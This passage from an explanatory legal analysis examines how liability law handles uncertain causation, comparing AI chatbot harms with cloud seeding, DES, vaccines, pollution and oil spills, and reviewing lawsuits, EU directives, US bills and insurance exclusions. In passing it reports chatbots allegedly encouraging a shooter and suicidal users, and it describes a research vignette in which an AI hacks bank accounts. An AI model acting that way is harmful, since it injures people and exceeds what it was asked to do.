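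Proof becomes harder when the user injures someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the court found the crime unforeseeable, OpenAI could win even if a log showed that ChatGPT had influenced him.

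### Which firm is answerable

In the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI both built the model and ran the service, so it is clear which firm to sue. In *Garcia*, Google did not run Character.AI, but it stayed in the case because the mother alleged that it had contributed underlying technology while knowing the risks. The claimant in *K.G.M.* sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the verdict, and the jury assigned 70% of the damages to Meta and 30% to YouTube, although no experiment had measured how much of the harm came from each app.

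In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people divide responsibility when an AI system is involved. They gave British and American participants short stories in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. In one version the user ordered the hacking, in another the user only asked for money, and in the third the system chose the goal as well as the method. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

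| Who decided what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame on AI | Blame on user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI system carried out the hacking in all three versions, so the ratings changed with who made the decision, not who acted last. Another experiment swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants then rated the person as more of a cause than the AI system had been for the same action. Adding the developer to the story reduced the user's rating but not the AI system's. If jurors reason in the same way, a company could benefit when a user acts on a chatbot's suggestion. But an adult who robs banks is a poor model for a distressed teenager, and the stories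 spelled out each party's role, which the two sides in a trial usually dispute.

The law does not let a jury assign fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people reassign the blame they would otherwise give the system. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases (a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data). Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI system. About 36% of those who passed the researchers' checks gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the system could bear no fault and asked them to divide it again.

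One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the system, then on the second attempt gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the deployer had absorbed the system's 15%, the victim's share would have stayed at 10%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $15,000 less under the second split than under the first.

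In 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault (73%), the victim, the user or both took on part of its share. This figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should absorb the whole share. If the system's share is instead divided among the others in proportion to their original fault, the victim or user received more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, but it may also include people who simply changed their minds, because the experiment had no group that divided the fault a second time without hearing about the legal rule. In a suicide case the user and the victim are the same person, so any blame that shifts to either would count against the family.

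### Hilbert's chain of design decisions

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that nobody needs to decide what an AI system intended, because people's decisions shape its behaviour at every stage. In an October 2026 article in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, Hilbert divides those decisions into five layers:

- Developers and investors choose the objective, which defines what training rewards.
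- Developers choose the training data and adjust the model's behaviour.
- Deployers choose the audience, the hidden instructions and the safeguards.
- Users write the prompts.
- Operators and users watch for harm after release and respond to it.

At each layer, a court would ask three questions: whether the party's decisions were deliberate conduct for which it can be held responsible, whether they caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility it should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a many-sided die whose manufacturer chooses how to weight it but not how a particular throw lands. A developer is therefore responsible for the range of replies that its design makes likely, even if nobody could have predicted the exact words. If another company removes the safeguards before releasing its own product, some of the responsibility shifts from the developer to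 that company.

This answers the common defence that a system is too unpredictable for anyone to be responsible. It also fits the evidence from rerunning, which measures how often a design gives a harmful reply without having to explain any single one. But the layers are much more useful for identifying who made which decisions than for showing that those decisions caused an injury. Every product results from human choices, and a complete record of OpenAI's would not show whether Adam Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

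The shares are also hard to calculate. Hilbert acknowledges that the layers affect one another, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, and that courts would divide responsibility by a rule instead of measuring it. Foreseeability may not exclude many cases, because almost any harmful reply belongs to some category that a developer could have anticipated.

Hilbert's claim that courts are converging on this approach is stronger than the record supports. The claim rests on four cases, of which *K.G.M.* is under appeal and *Garcia* ended in a settlement. Hilbert writes that a company "was held liable" in a third, *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screens job applicants, but the 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to go forward. Hilbert also has a stake in the subject, having given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. In the article, Hilbert thanks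 Matt Bergman, a lawyer who represents more than 4,000 clients in lawsuits against social media companies.

Even Hilbert thinks that claimants need more help where a firm controls the evidence, and proposes that courts presume a defect in some cases unless the firm shows otherwise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also thinks existing law can deal with AI, and opposes technology-specific legislation partly because large companies would influence how lawmakers wrote it. Leaving judges to work out the answers case by case would avoid that problem, but the first families to sue would have to pay to prove how the systems work.

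### Harms with no known victim

All of this assumes that somebody has come to court with an injury. If an AI assistant slowly shifts public opinion, nobody sues, because no voter knows that the assistant was responsible. The provider could search its logs and rerun thousands of chats to show that its assistant favored one side, but no claimant would ask it to. A clerk who loses a job to automation knows about the loss but cannot trace it to a particular output. Nobody can begin the four steps of proof in either case.

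State governments can sue without an injured claimant. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The attorneys general cite suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and harm to critical thinking, which would be hard for any one student to prove.

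In a case about deceptive claims, a state generally doesn't have to show that the product injured a particular person. It has to show that the company misled the public, in this case by claiming that ChatGPT was safer than it was. Company records and repeated tests of the model can help prove that. At the start of December 2026, the eight suits were only weeks old and no court had ruled on their merits. If the states win, they may obtain penalties or changes to the product, but only for claims by OpenAI that they can prove were misleading. It would be much harder, for example, to hold a company liable this way for a slow shift in its users' opinions if it had never promised political neutrality.

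## Liability rules for when the cause cannot be proved

When cloud seeding or a chatbot harms a few people in a large group and nobody can tell which few, usually none of them receives compensation under ordinary liability law. Legislators and scholars have proposed excusing claimants from proving fault, requiring the defendant to disprove causation, or dividing damages according to the probability of causation or market share. How much each rule helps depends on how much the activity raised the risk.

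### The probability of causation

Relative risk, or RR, is the rate of a loss among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If exposure only ever adds losses, the probability that it caused a particular exposed person's loss is

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose natural floods would damage 100 homes in a region and seeding damages 10 more. RR is 110/100, or 1.1, and the probability of causation is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Each of the 110 households can show only a 9% chance that seeding caused its damage, so under the preponderance standard none receives compensation. If seeding instead damages 120 more homes, RR is 2.2 and the probability is about 55%. All 220 households then receive compensation, including the 100 that would have flooded anyway.

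The outcome changes at a relative risk (RR) of 2, so some American courts ask whether an exposure doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied that test and ruled against families who blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects.

The formula can understate the chance of causation when an activity prevents some losses and causes others. Suppose seeding moves the rain, sparing 20 of the 100 homes and flooding 30 others. The total is again 110 and RR is still 1.1, but seeding caused 30 of the 110 floods, or 27%.

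### Paying in proportion

Under proportional liability, the defendant pays each claimant a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. In *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), the economist Steven Shavell compared this rule with the ordinary threshold and showed that only proportional liability reliably makes a defendant's expected payments equal the harm it causes. The table applies both rules to the flooded homes, with 100 natural losses and damage of $10,000 each.

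| Homes flooded by seeding | Probability of causation | Harm done | Paid under the preponderance standard | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 99 | just under 50% | $990,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| 120 | 55% | $1.2 million | $2.2 million | $1.2 million |

The preponderance standard gives the operator poor incentives whether it adds few floods or many. If it adds 10, it has no financial reason to prevent them. If it adds 120, it can avoid $2.2 million in liability by cutting the number to 99, although that prevents only $210,000 of damage, and it then has no financial reason to cut further.

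The objection to proportional liability is that it pays the wrong people the wrong amounts. In the first row, each of the 110 households receives $909. The ten that seeding flooded are left with most of their loss, and the other hundred get money for a natural flood. Shavell's argument aims to make the operator bear the cost of what it does, so it doesn't depend on fairness to individuals. The objection can also be answered on fairness grounds, because no rule can pay only the ten if nobody can identify them.

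It is harder to answer the practical objection that nobody would hire a meteorologist to recover $909. The rule therefore needs a way to combine many small claims, which judges refused to allow for both the Michigan farmer and the Rapid City families.

The rule also requires a court to choose a value for RR, and for seeding the range of estimates usually includes no effect. An error matters less than it would under a threshold rule, however. Mistaking an RR of 1.15 for 1.1 reduces each payment from 13% of the loss to 9%, whereas under a threshold rule a small error near an RR of 2 can decide whether everyone is paid in full or nobody is paid.

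Courts have adopted the idea mainly in medicine. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim over a delayed cancer diagnosis that had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Many US states now let patients recover for a lost chance, but courts have seldom extended this to other fields. Britain's highest court went further in 2006 and held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos each owed only a share of the damages for the resulting cancer, mesothelioma. Parliament reversed the ruling within months so that victims could collect the whole sum from any one employer. Proportional liability also reduces awards, so claimants who can already win have reason to oppose it.

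In AI cases, the rule would suit a family when a defect plausibly caused a death but the probability that it did is below 50%. In the earlier chatbot example, there was about a 24% chance that the defect caused the death, so on a loss of $1 million the family would receive about $240,000 instead of nothing. Nobody has measured how much such a reply raises the risk of death, so the jury would still have to guess, but it would guess the probability itself rather than whether it exceeds 50%.

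Group evidence can also support a claim for the group's whole loss. The 2025 essay *California Wildfires and the Legal Implications of Cloudseeding* suggests that a ski resort could claim for the snow it lost over a season because of many seeding flights upwind, without proving what happened on any one day. This is sound in principle, but one season is too short to distinguish the loss from chance. If storms vary as much as in the earlier examples (a standard deviation of half the mean, with 25 storms a winter), the season's total varies by about 10% through chance alone, so a 10% loss would be within the normal range. Over ten winters, chance variation falls to about 3% and the loss would stand out, but most legal claims expire well before then.

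Claimants of this type are more promising for AI, because a single institution can bear the costs of harm to thousands of people. Hilbert counts nearly 800 school districts among those suing social media companies. A district can compare its spending on counselling before and after a product arrived, though it still has to rule out everything else that changed.

### Strict liability

Two US states have imposed strict liability on cloud seeders, and several have rejected it.

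Pennsylvania and West Virginia make cloud seeders pay for droughts and damaging storms regardless of fault. Under Pennsylvania's law, as published in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 3 P.S. Agriculture § 1114. Damage compensation* (2025), a licensee who causes a drought "as determined by the board" must compensate farmers, and one who causes heavy downpours or storms that damage land must compensate property owners. The state board, rather than a jury, thus decides cause, which may produce a better-informed decision. But the law still requires that the licensee caused the harm. Davis also warned in 1970 that a judge might not read the provision as imposing liability without fault, since it does not use those words.

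Texas took the opposite course. Under the code published by the Texas Legislature, seeding with a licence and permit is not an "ultrahazardous activity", a label that would make the seeder liable without fault. The code also keeps the permit out of evidence, so a seeder who is sued can't cite it as proof of care. Illinois and Wisconsin likewise reject strict liability, though in Wisconsin, according to the state legislature's text, this protection depends on compliance with the licence and permit rules. In Colorado, according to Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 36-20-123* (2026), merely releasing material into the air under an authorised project is neither a trespass nor a nuisance. But seeding without a permit is negligence per se, meaning the breach itself counts as carelessness. Wisconsin has a similar provision.

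These laws give operators a reason to get a permit, but they change little for claimants, who must still prove that seeding caused the flood. The Australian state of Victoria went furthest in the operators' favour with a 1967 law that gave authorised rainmakers complete immunity for damage from the rain they made. Davis thought such immunity would encourage seeding at first, but that people left without compensation would probably ask their legislators for laws against it.

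Strict liability makes cause somewhat easier to prove. Under negligence, a claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened if the seeding had been careful, but under strict liability only that it would not have happened without seeding. Suppose that 100 homes would flood without seeding, 106 with careful seeding and 110 with careless seeding. Carelessness then accounts for 4 of the 110 floods, or under 4%, while seeding as a whole accounts for 10, or about 9%. Even the higher share is far too small for a claimant to win.

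For a chatbot, the same change would mean that a family no longer had to argue over what a better design would have looked like, and the firm would also be liable for the harmful replies that even a good design gives. But comparing the chatbot with no chatbot at all could also favour the firm. If the product steers more people towards help than it harms, the average user is safer with it, and group-level evidence will weigh against liability even in cases where the chatbot did cause a death.

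A Rhode Island Senate bill introduced in 2025 would have applied a narrower form of strict liability to AI. A developer would have been liable to people other than the user when its model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human had done it. The claimant would still have had to prove that the model's conduct was the factual and proximate cause of the injury (a proximate cause is one close enough to the injury for the law to count it). The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

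Critics usually object that strict liability discourages useful activities by making operators pay for harms that no reasonable care could prevent. Davis replies, in the case of cloud seeding, that a project is justified only if society gains from it overall, and a project with a net gain can afford to compensate the people it injures. This argument is persuasive where the operator collects the gain, but weaker for public research and for AI models that developers give away.

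### Presumptions and the duty to hand over evidence

A presumption of causation requires the defendant to prove that it did not cause the harm. Conklin and Blount describe a proposal for cloud seeding modelled on the US scheme for vaccine injuries. A state would draw up a table matching types of operation with types of loss. For example, the table could cover certain damage that occurs within a set time after hail suppression. If a loss fitted the table, seeding would be presumed to have caused it unless the operator proved otherwise.

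Conklin and Blount reject a presumption that seeding caused the harm because a seeder can no more prove that seeding did not cause a storm than a farmer can prove that it did. They are right about individual storms, where a presumption only decides who loses when nobody can know the cause. But their objection depends on what counts as disproof. If the operator may rely on statistics, it can show that 91% of such floods are natural and win every case, as it does now. If it must prove what happened in the particular storm, it loses every case and pays for all 110 floods, eleven times the harm it did.

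They also discuss a "benefit of the doubt" standard, borrowed from US veterans' claims, under which the claimant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. They fear that this standard too could expose seeders to claims of hundreds of millions of dollars. By the arithmetic above, it would make almost no difference, because it lowers the bar only from just over 50% to exactly 50%, and the typical flooded household reaches only 9%. It would matter only if courts treated an absence of evidence as an even balance, which is a real possibility where evidence is so scarce.

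Presuming causation makes more sense when the defendant has the evidence, or can easily produce it, and the claimant can't. An AI company can rerun its model to test what caused the harm, whereas a cloud-seeding company can't rerun the weather without seeding. The presumption gives the AI company good reason to run the test and share the results, because it would otherwise lose by default.

The European Union has built this idea into its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court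 must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. Article 10 sets out when the court presumes part of the claimant's case.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
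| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

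Under these rules, a family in an EU country whose son died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would ask for the logs, the model version and the safety tests. If the firm withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If it complied, experts could rerun the conversation and might show that the system gave harmful replies twenty times as often as a safer design. Suicide is arguably the kind of harm typically consistent with a defect that makes a chatbot encourage suicidal thoughts, so the court could then presume that the defect caused the death. The firm would have to rebut that presumption with evidence about the son's illness or circumstances. National courts have yet to settle whether it could do so with statistics alone, by showing that most people in such distress would have died anyway. The seeding proposal depends on the same question.

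The rule in the last row of the table helps claimants less than it appears to, because they must still show that the causal link is likely. It substantially eases the burden of proof in countries where judges ordinarily require something close to certainty, but adds little where the standard is already "more likely than not". A claimant who can show only a 9% chance of causation fails in both kinds of country.

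The directive also compensates only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, so it does not cover a lost job, a rejected loan or a changed opinion. A company may argue that its chatbot's replies are information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over mistaken health advice printed in a newspaper. The comparison is imperfect, since a newspaper column is written once by a person, while a chatbot's reply comes from software whose design the claimant is challenging.

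The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 as a companion to the product liability rules, would have covered claims based on fault, including some that fall outside those rules, such as claims of discrimination by an AI system. Article 3 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Article 4 would have created a presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

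Article 4 was fair to firms, because they could have tested the presumed link by rerunning their systems. But it would have done little for claimants in suicide cases, where the link that is hard to prove is usually the one between the output and the death.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) nevertheless places both directives within a wider move towards lightening the claimant's burden. Some scholars would go beyond rebuttable presumptions and treat certain AI systems as defective or dangerous in themselves. That would establish a defect but, like strict liability, would not establish that the defect harmed the claimant.

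### Dividing a loss among several firms

Sometimes the claimant knows what caused the injury but not whose product it was. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours that she blamed on it. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not show which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would owe a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

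New York's highest court adopted a stricter version in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by share of the national market, and a company had to pay even if it could prove that a claimant's mother had taken another company's pills. The court aimed to charge each maker for the total risk it had created, which is close to Shavell's reasoning.

Market-share liability fits cloud seeding badly. Conklin and Blount mention it for areas with several operators and expect courts to see it as stretching an already thin causal link. In the DES cases, plaintiffs had strong evidence that the drug caused the disease but could not identify the manufacturer. In a seeding case, records often identify the operator, but it is unclear whether seeding had any effect. Market share is also hard to measure sensibly. In the Idaho experiments, the snow produced per minute of seeding varied fivefold,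 so an operator that released 70% of the silver iodide may have produced far more or far less than 70% of the added snow.

Most chatbot lawsuits don't need the rule either, since the user's account identifies the provider. The rule fits voice-cloning fraud better, because the victim knows that the fake call caused the loss but not which of several voice tools made it. But voice tools differ from one another, while all DES came from the same formula. Courts have often refused market-share claims where products carried different risks, as with guns and many asbestos goods. Dividing liability by sales would make a careful AI company pay for harm caused by a careless company's product.

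With AI, a court could correct for this by testing the products. Suppose company A has 80% of the users and its tool complies with 1% of requests to imitate a stranger's voice, while company B has 20% and its tool complies with half. Weighting each market share by its compliance rate gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for B, so A would owe about 7% of the damages and B about 93%. B's share should probably be even higher, because fraudsters would soon learn which tool to use. The calculation also assumes that whoever supplied the tool can be found and sued. If a fraudster used a modified open-weight model, the traceable companies would pay for harm done with somebody else's tool.

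Here the rule would also give companies a useful incentive to keep records. A defendant escapes liability by proving that the recording was not its own, so a company that kept a searchable fingerprint of everything its tool produced could clear itself at little expense, while one that kept no records would have to pay its share.

Job losses present another version of the problem. Suppose that employers cut 6 jobs in every 100 in occupations exposed to AI and 2 in every 100 elsewhere, and that AI causes the whole difference. The relative risk (RR) is then 3, and each dismissed worker in an exposed occupation has a two-thirds chance of having lost the job to AI, which meets the standard of proof. If workers could not identify which supplier's AI was responsible, a court could divide liability among suppliers by market share. But the claim would still fail, because selling a product that lets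 an employer manage with fewer staff is not a legal wrong, and rules about causation do not change that.

The US hazardous-waste law, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, treats multiple contributors more harshly. It makes four groups pay for cleaning up a contaminated site: its present owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the waste arrived, the firms that arranged for their waste to go there, and the transporters who chose the site. Liability is strict and usually joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one of them and leave that party to recover shares from the rest. The government does not have to show that a particular company's barrels leaked, only that the company's waste went to the site and that hazardous substances of the same kind are there.

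A defendant can pay only a share of the cost by showing a reasonable basis for dividing it. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's estimate for two railways that had owned part of a polluted site in California. The judge multiplied their 19% of the land by the 45% of the time that they had leased it out and by the 66% of the contamination involving chemicals found on their part. The judge then raised the result, about 6%, by half to allow for error, making 9%. This rough method let the court assign a share without measuring exactly how much of the contamination came from the railways' land.

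Something similar could work for an AI product with a known fault and several firms behind it. Hilbert lists who owes what share "when many hands build one system" among the gaps in existing law, and suggests environmental regulation as one model for reform. The new EU directive already makes firms jointly and severally liable where each is responsible for the same damage, so an injured person need not work out whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. This matters most across borders, as in Tran's example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The local company's liability for bad advice may be fairly clear, but the model developer's is unsettled.

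The objection is that a large developer would end up paying for the recklessness of small companies that had altered its model and then gone bankrupt. Letting developers prove how the harm should be divided, as the railways did, partly answers this. Logs and tests would make the division far more precise than one based on acreage. A developer that could show its original model refused a request until a customer altered the model would have a strong case for a small share of the liability.

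The waste law covers the cost of cleaning up contamination, which can be measured in the soil, but it does not help people prove what caused an injury. A neighbour who blames the site for a cancer has to bring a separate claim and prove the cause in the ordinary way. A farmer who found silver in the rainwater would likewise have to prove the cause of any loss.

### AI liability bills in the United States

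The American proposals on AI concentrate on who can be sued and for what kind of failure. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers could be liable too if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill defines harm broadly, to include financial loss and psychological distress. As introduced, it would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue. But an injured person would have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the developer's failure was a proximate cause of the harm.

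Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided that the developers published specified information about the model and its design and kept it up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The professional would still be responsible to the client, but even a claimant who could prove the cause might have no claim against the developer. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

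California has already enacted a narrower measure, AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still present evidence on foreseeability, other people's fault and causation, including evidence that the claimant would have suffered the same loss without the system. A family with a 24% probability of causation would recover nothing under AB 316 or either federal bill.

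## Insurance and compensation funds

Michael Reinbold's own insurance had covered part of his crop loss before he sued over the Michigan hailstorm. Hail insurance covers hail damage regardless of what produced the hail, so it can compensate people without a finding of who caused their loss. Someone still has to decide who pays into such a scheme, which events trigger a payment, what evidence claimants need and how much the scheme will pay. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible, so the injured person normally has to prove the cause first.

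### Insurance for cloud seeders

To get a permit in some states, cloud seeders must show that they could pay damages. Davis cites Florida, Oregon, Colorado and Oklahoma as examples, and says applicants can post a bond or prove they have liability insurance.

Liability insurance protects a claimant who wins against a company that can't pay, but it does not help the claimant win. A US liability insurer normally runs the defence when someone sues its policyholder, choosing the lawyers and paying the expert witnesses. Since legal reviewers have found no award of damages against a cloud seeder, seeders' premiums have probably paid mainly for this defence. It can be worth a great deal in a case as expensive as Yuba City's, so a farmer who sues may face an opponent with far more money for experts.

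Davis also warned that requiring insurance would stop cloud seeding if no insurer would sell cover at a reasonable price. He blamed "insurer timidity" as well as the alarming language in seeding laws.

### Compensation for federal seeding

The federal government has legal defences that a company lacks. *Federal Weather Modification Projects* (Ferdon, 1984) examines how these defences would affect people harmed by CREST, a proposed Department of the Interior test that would seed winter storms for about five years to add snow to the mountains that feed the Colorado River. Officials expected up to 15% more snow and about 410,000 more acre-feet of water a year. The extra snow could also cause avalanches, floods and damage to buildings, but the proposal set aside no money for compensation because officials thought ordinary lawsuits would be enough.

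Ferdon disagreed. The law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims over policy choices, which would probably include the decision to seed clouds. It also requires each claimant to state a sum in advance, a rule that had blocked the Rapid City families' class action. A 1928 law shields the government from liability for floods, although courts disagreed over whether it applies outside flood-control projects.

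Ferdon proposed a different route, through the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. If the government does not offer payment, the owner can sue for it without proving carelessness, and the government's immunity from negligence suits is no defence. In one precedent, federal work changed the course of the Missouri River, which then dumped thousands of tons of sand on private land. A court found a taking even though the government had not put the sand there directly. Ferdon argued that seeding might similarly use private land to store the public's snow.

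Occasional extra snow would probably not be enough. Courts look for an invasion that is permanent, continuous or often repeated, such as low flights over a property every two minutes, and CREST would have seeded only in winter and irregularly. Ferdon also acknowledged that the owner would still have to prove that seeding caused the damage, which earlier claimants had failed to do.

Ferdon recommended that Congress make the government prove that cloud seeding had not caused the damage, or at least provide claimants with independent experts. The government could pay for compensation by selling the added water or taxing the people who benefited from it. At an illustrative $10 an acre-foot, 410,000 acre-feet would raise $4.1 million a year. Three years of sales would roughly cover the $12.2 million of damage that Ferdon reports from a natural flood along the Colorado in 1983. But the government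 would first have to prove how much water seeding had added, and evidence good enough to support a sale would also help a flooded landowner in court. A tax on beneficiaries would avoid that difficulty.

### The vaccine injury programme

According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market and others had raised their prices. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against, goes into a trust fund that held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

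Claimants to the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and when the first symptoms must appear. If a claim matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government can defeat the claim only by proving another cause. For other injuries, the claimant must offer a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect and a suitable interval between the dose and the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. Officials called special masters decide the claims. The fund pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, with no fixed limit on medical costs. It usually pays the claimant's lawyers even if the claim fails.

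HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the programme, shows how 11,050 petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 led to compensation:

| Route to payment | Petitions | Share | Conclusion about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government concedes | 4,010 | 36% | The vaccine probably caused the injury, or the claim matches the table |
| A special master or judge rules for the claimant | 534 | 5% | The vaccine probably caused the injury, or the claim matches the table |
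| The two sides settle | 6,506 | 59% | None |

Settlements have recently made up a smaller share of compensated cases. Pearlman (2025), a Justice Department official, reported 1,452 compensated cases between June 2024 and November 2025, of which 691 (48%) were settlements of claims the government had not conceded.

Hilbert cites the long-run figure of about 60% as evidence that a pooled fund can work for AI harms, where the cause is similarly uncertain. The figure does show that a fund can pay many people without deciding the cause in each case. But both sides settle based on what a special master would probably decide, which they can predict from decades of medical research and earlier rulings. No comparable research and rulings exist for chatbots.

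The programme also still has to decide whether a vaccine can cause a given kind of injury. It dismissed 4,342 petitions in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, a surge that came from claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which it found no credible evidence. Officials added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017. Petitions averaged 466 a year from 2005 to 2014 and 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025, and KFF suggests that the wider table may be one reason for the increase.

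A separate federal fund compensates people injured by vaccines and drugs used in emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. Most of these products have no table of presumed injuries, claimants pay their own lawyers, and agency staff decide claims without a hearing. By June 2026 the fund had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or under 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The older vaccine injury programme has compensated about half of the petitions it has decided. The emergency fund's stricter rules on evidence probably account for much of the difference, though some may come from weaker claims.

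### Pools for oil spills and nuclear accidents

Horton, Parker and Keith, in *Liability for Solar Geoengineering* (2015), looked for models among existing international schemes. The most developed of these dates from the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. The ship had a Bermudan owner, was registered in Liberia, and was chartered by an American company that had sub-chartered it to British Petroleum. Its oil reached the coasts of Britain and France.

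Governments responded with treaties that made tanker owners strictly liable up to a limit and required them to insure. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. A separate fund, paid for by companies and public bodies that import oil, covers losses above the limit and cases where the owner cannot pay or nobody is liable. While governments were ratifying the treaties, the shipping and oil industries set up voluntary versions of the liability scheme and the fund.

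| Layer | Who pays | Limit per spill, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer | Up to $165 million |
| Main fund | Oil importers | $375 million, including the first layer |
| Supplementary fund, which states may join | Oil importers | $1.3 billion, including both other layers |

Governments raised the limits several times after damage from large spills exceeded them. A 1963 European treaty similarly divides the cost of a nuclear accident among the plant's operator, the country where the plant stands and all member countries.

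Horton and colleagues recommend such a fund for solar geoengineering, but they estimate that damage could reach $10 billion in a badly affected country the size of Indonesia and $100 billion in one the size of China. The oil funds also had an easier task, since investigators can usually trace a slick to a ship. For a drought or flood after geoengineering, Horton and colleagues suggest using climate models to estimate how much likelier the event had become. This is the same calculation as for the probability of causation, and some studies of extreme weather have already found probabilities above 50%. Governments asked to pay would still have a strong incentive to dispute the models.

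### How insurers have responded to AI

Until recently, most businesses' general liability policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered harm from it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, made three AI exclusions available. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, as Rosanes (2026) explains in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The other two are limited to advertising injury and to a firm's products and completed work. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states, though these records do not show how many businesses have lost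 cover.

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' trade association Big I, quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any machine-learning system able to create content or responses. A firm could therefore lose cover if an AI tool it used to investigate one accident contributed to another.

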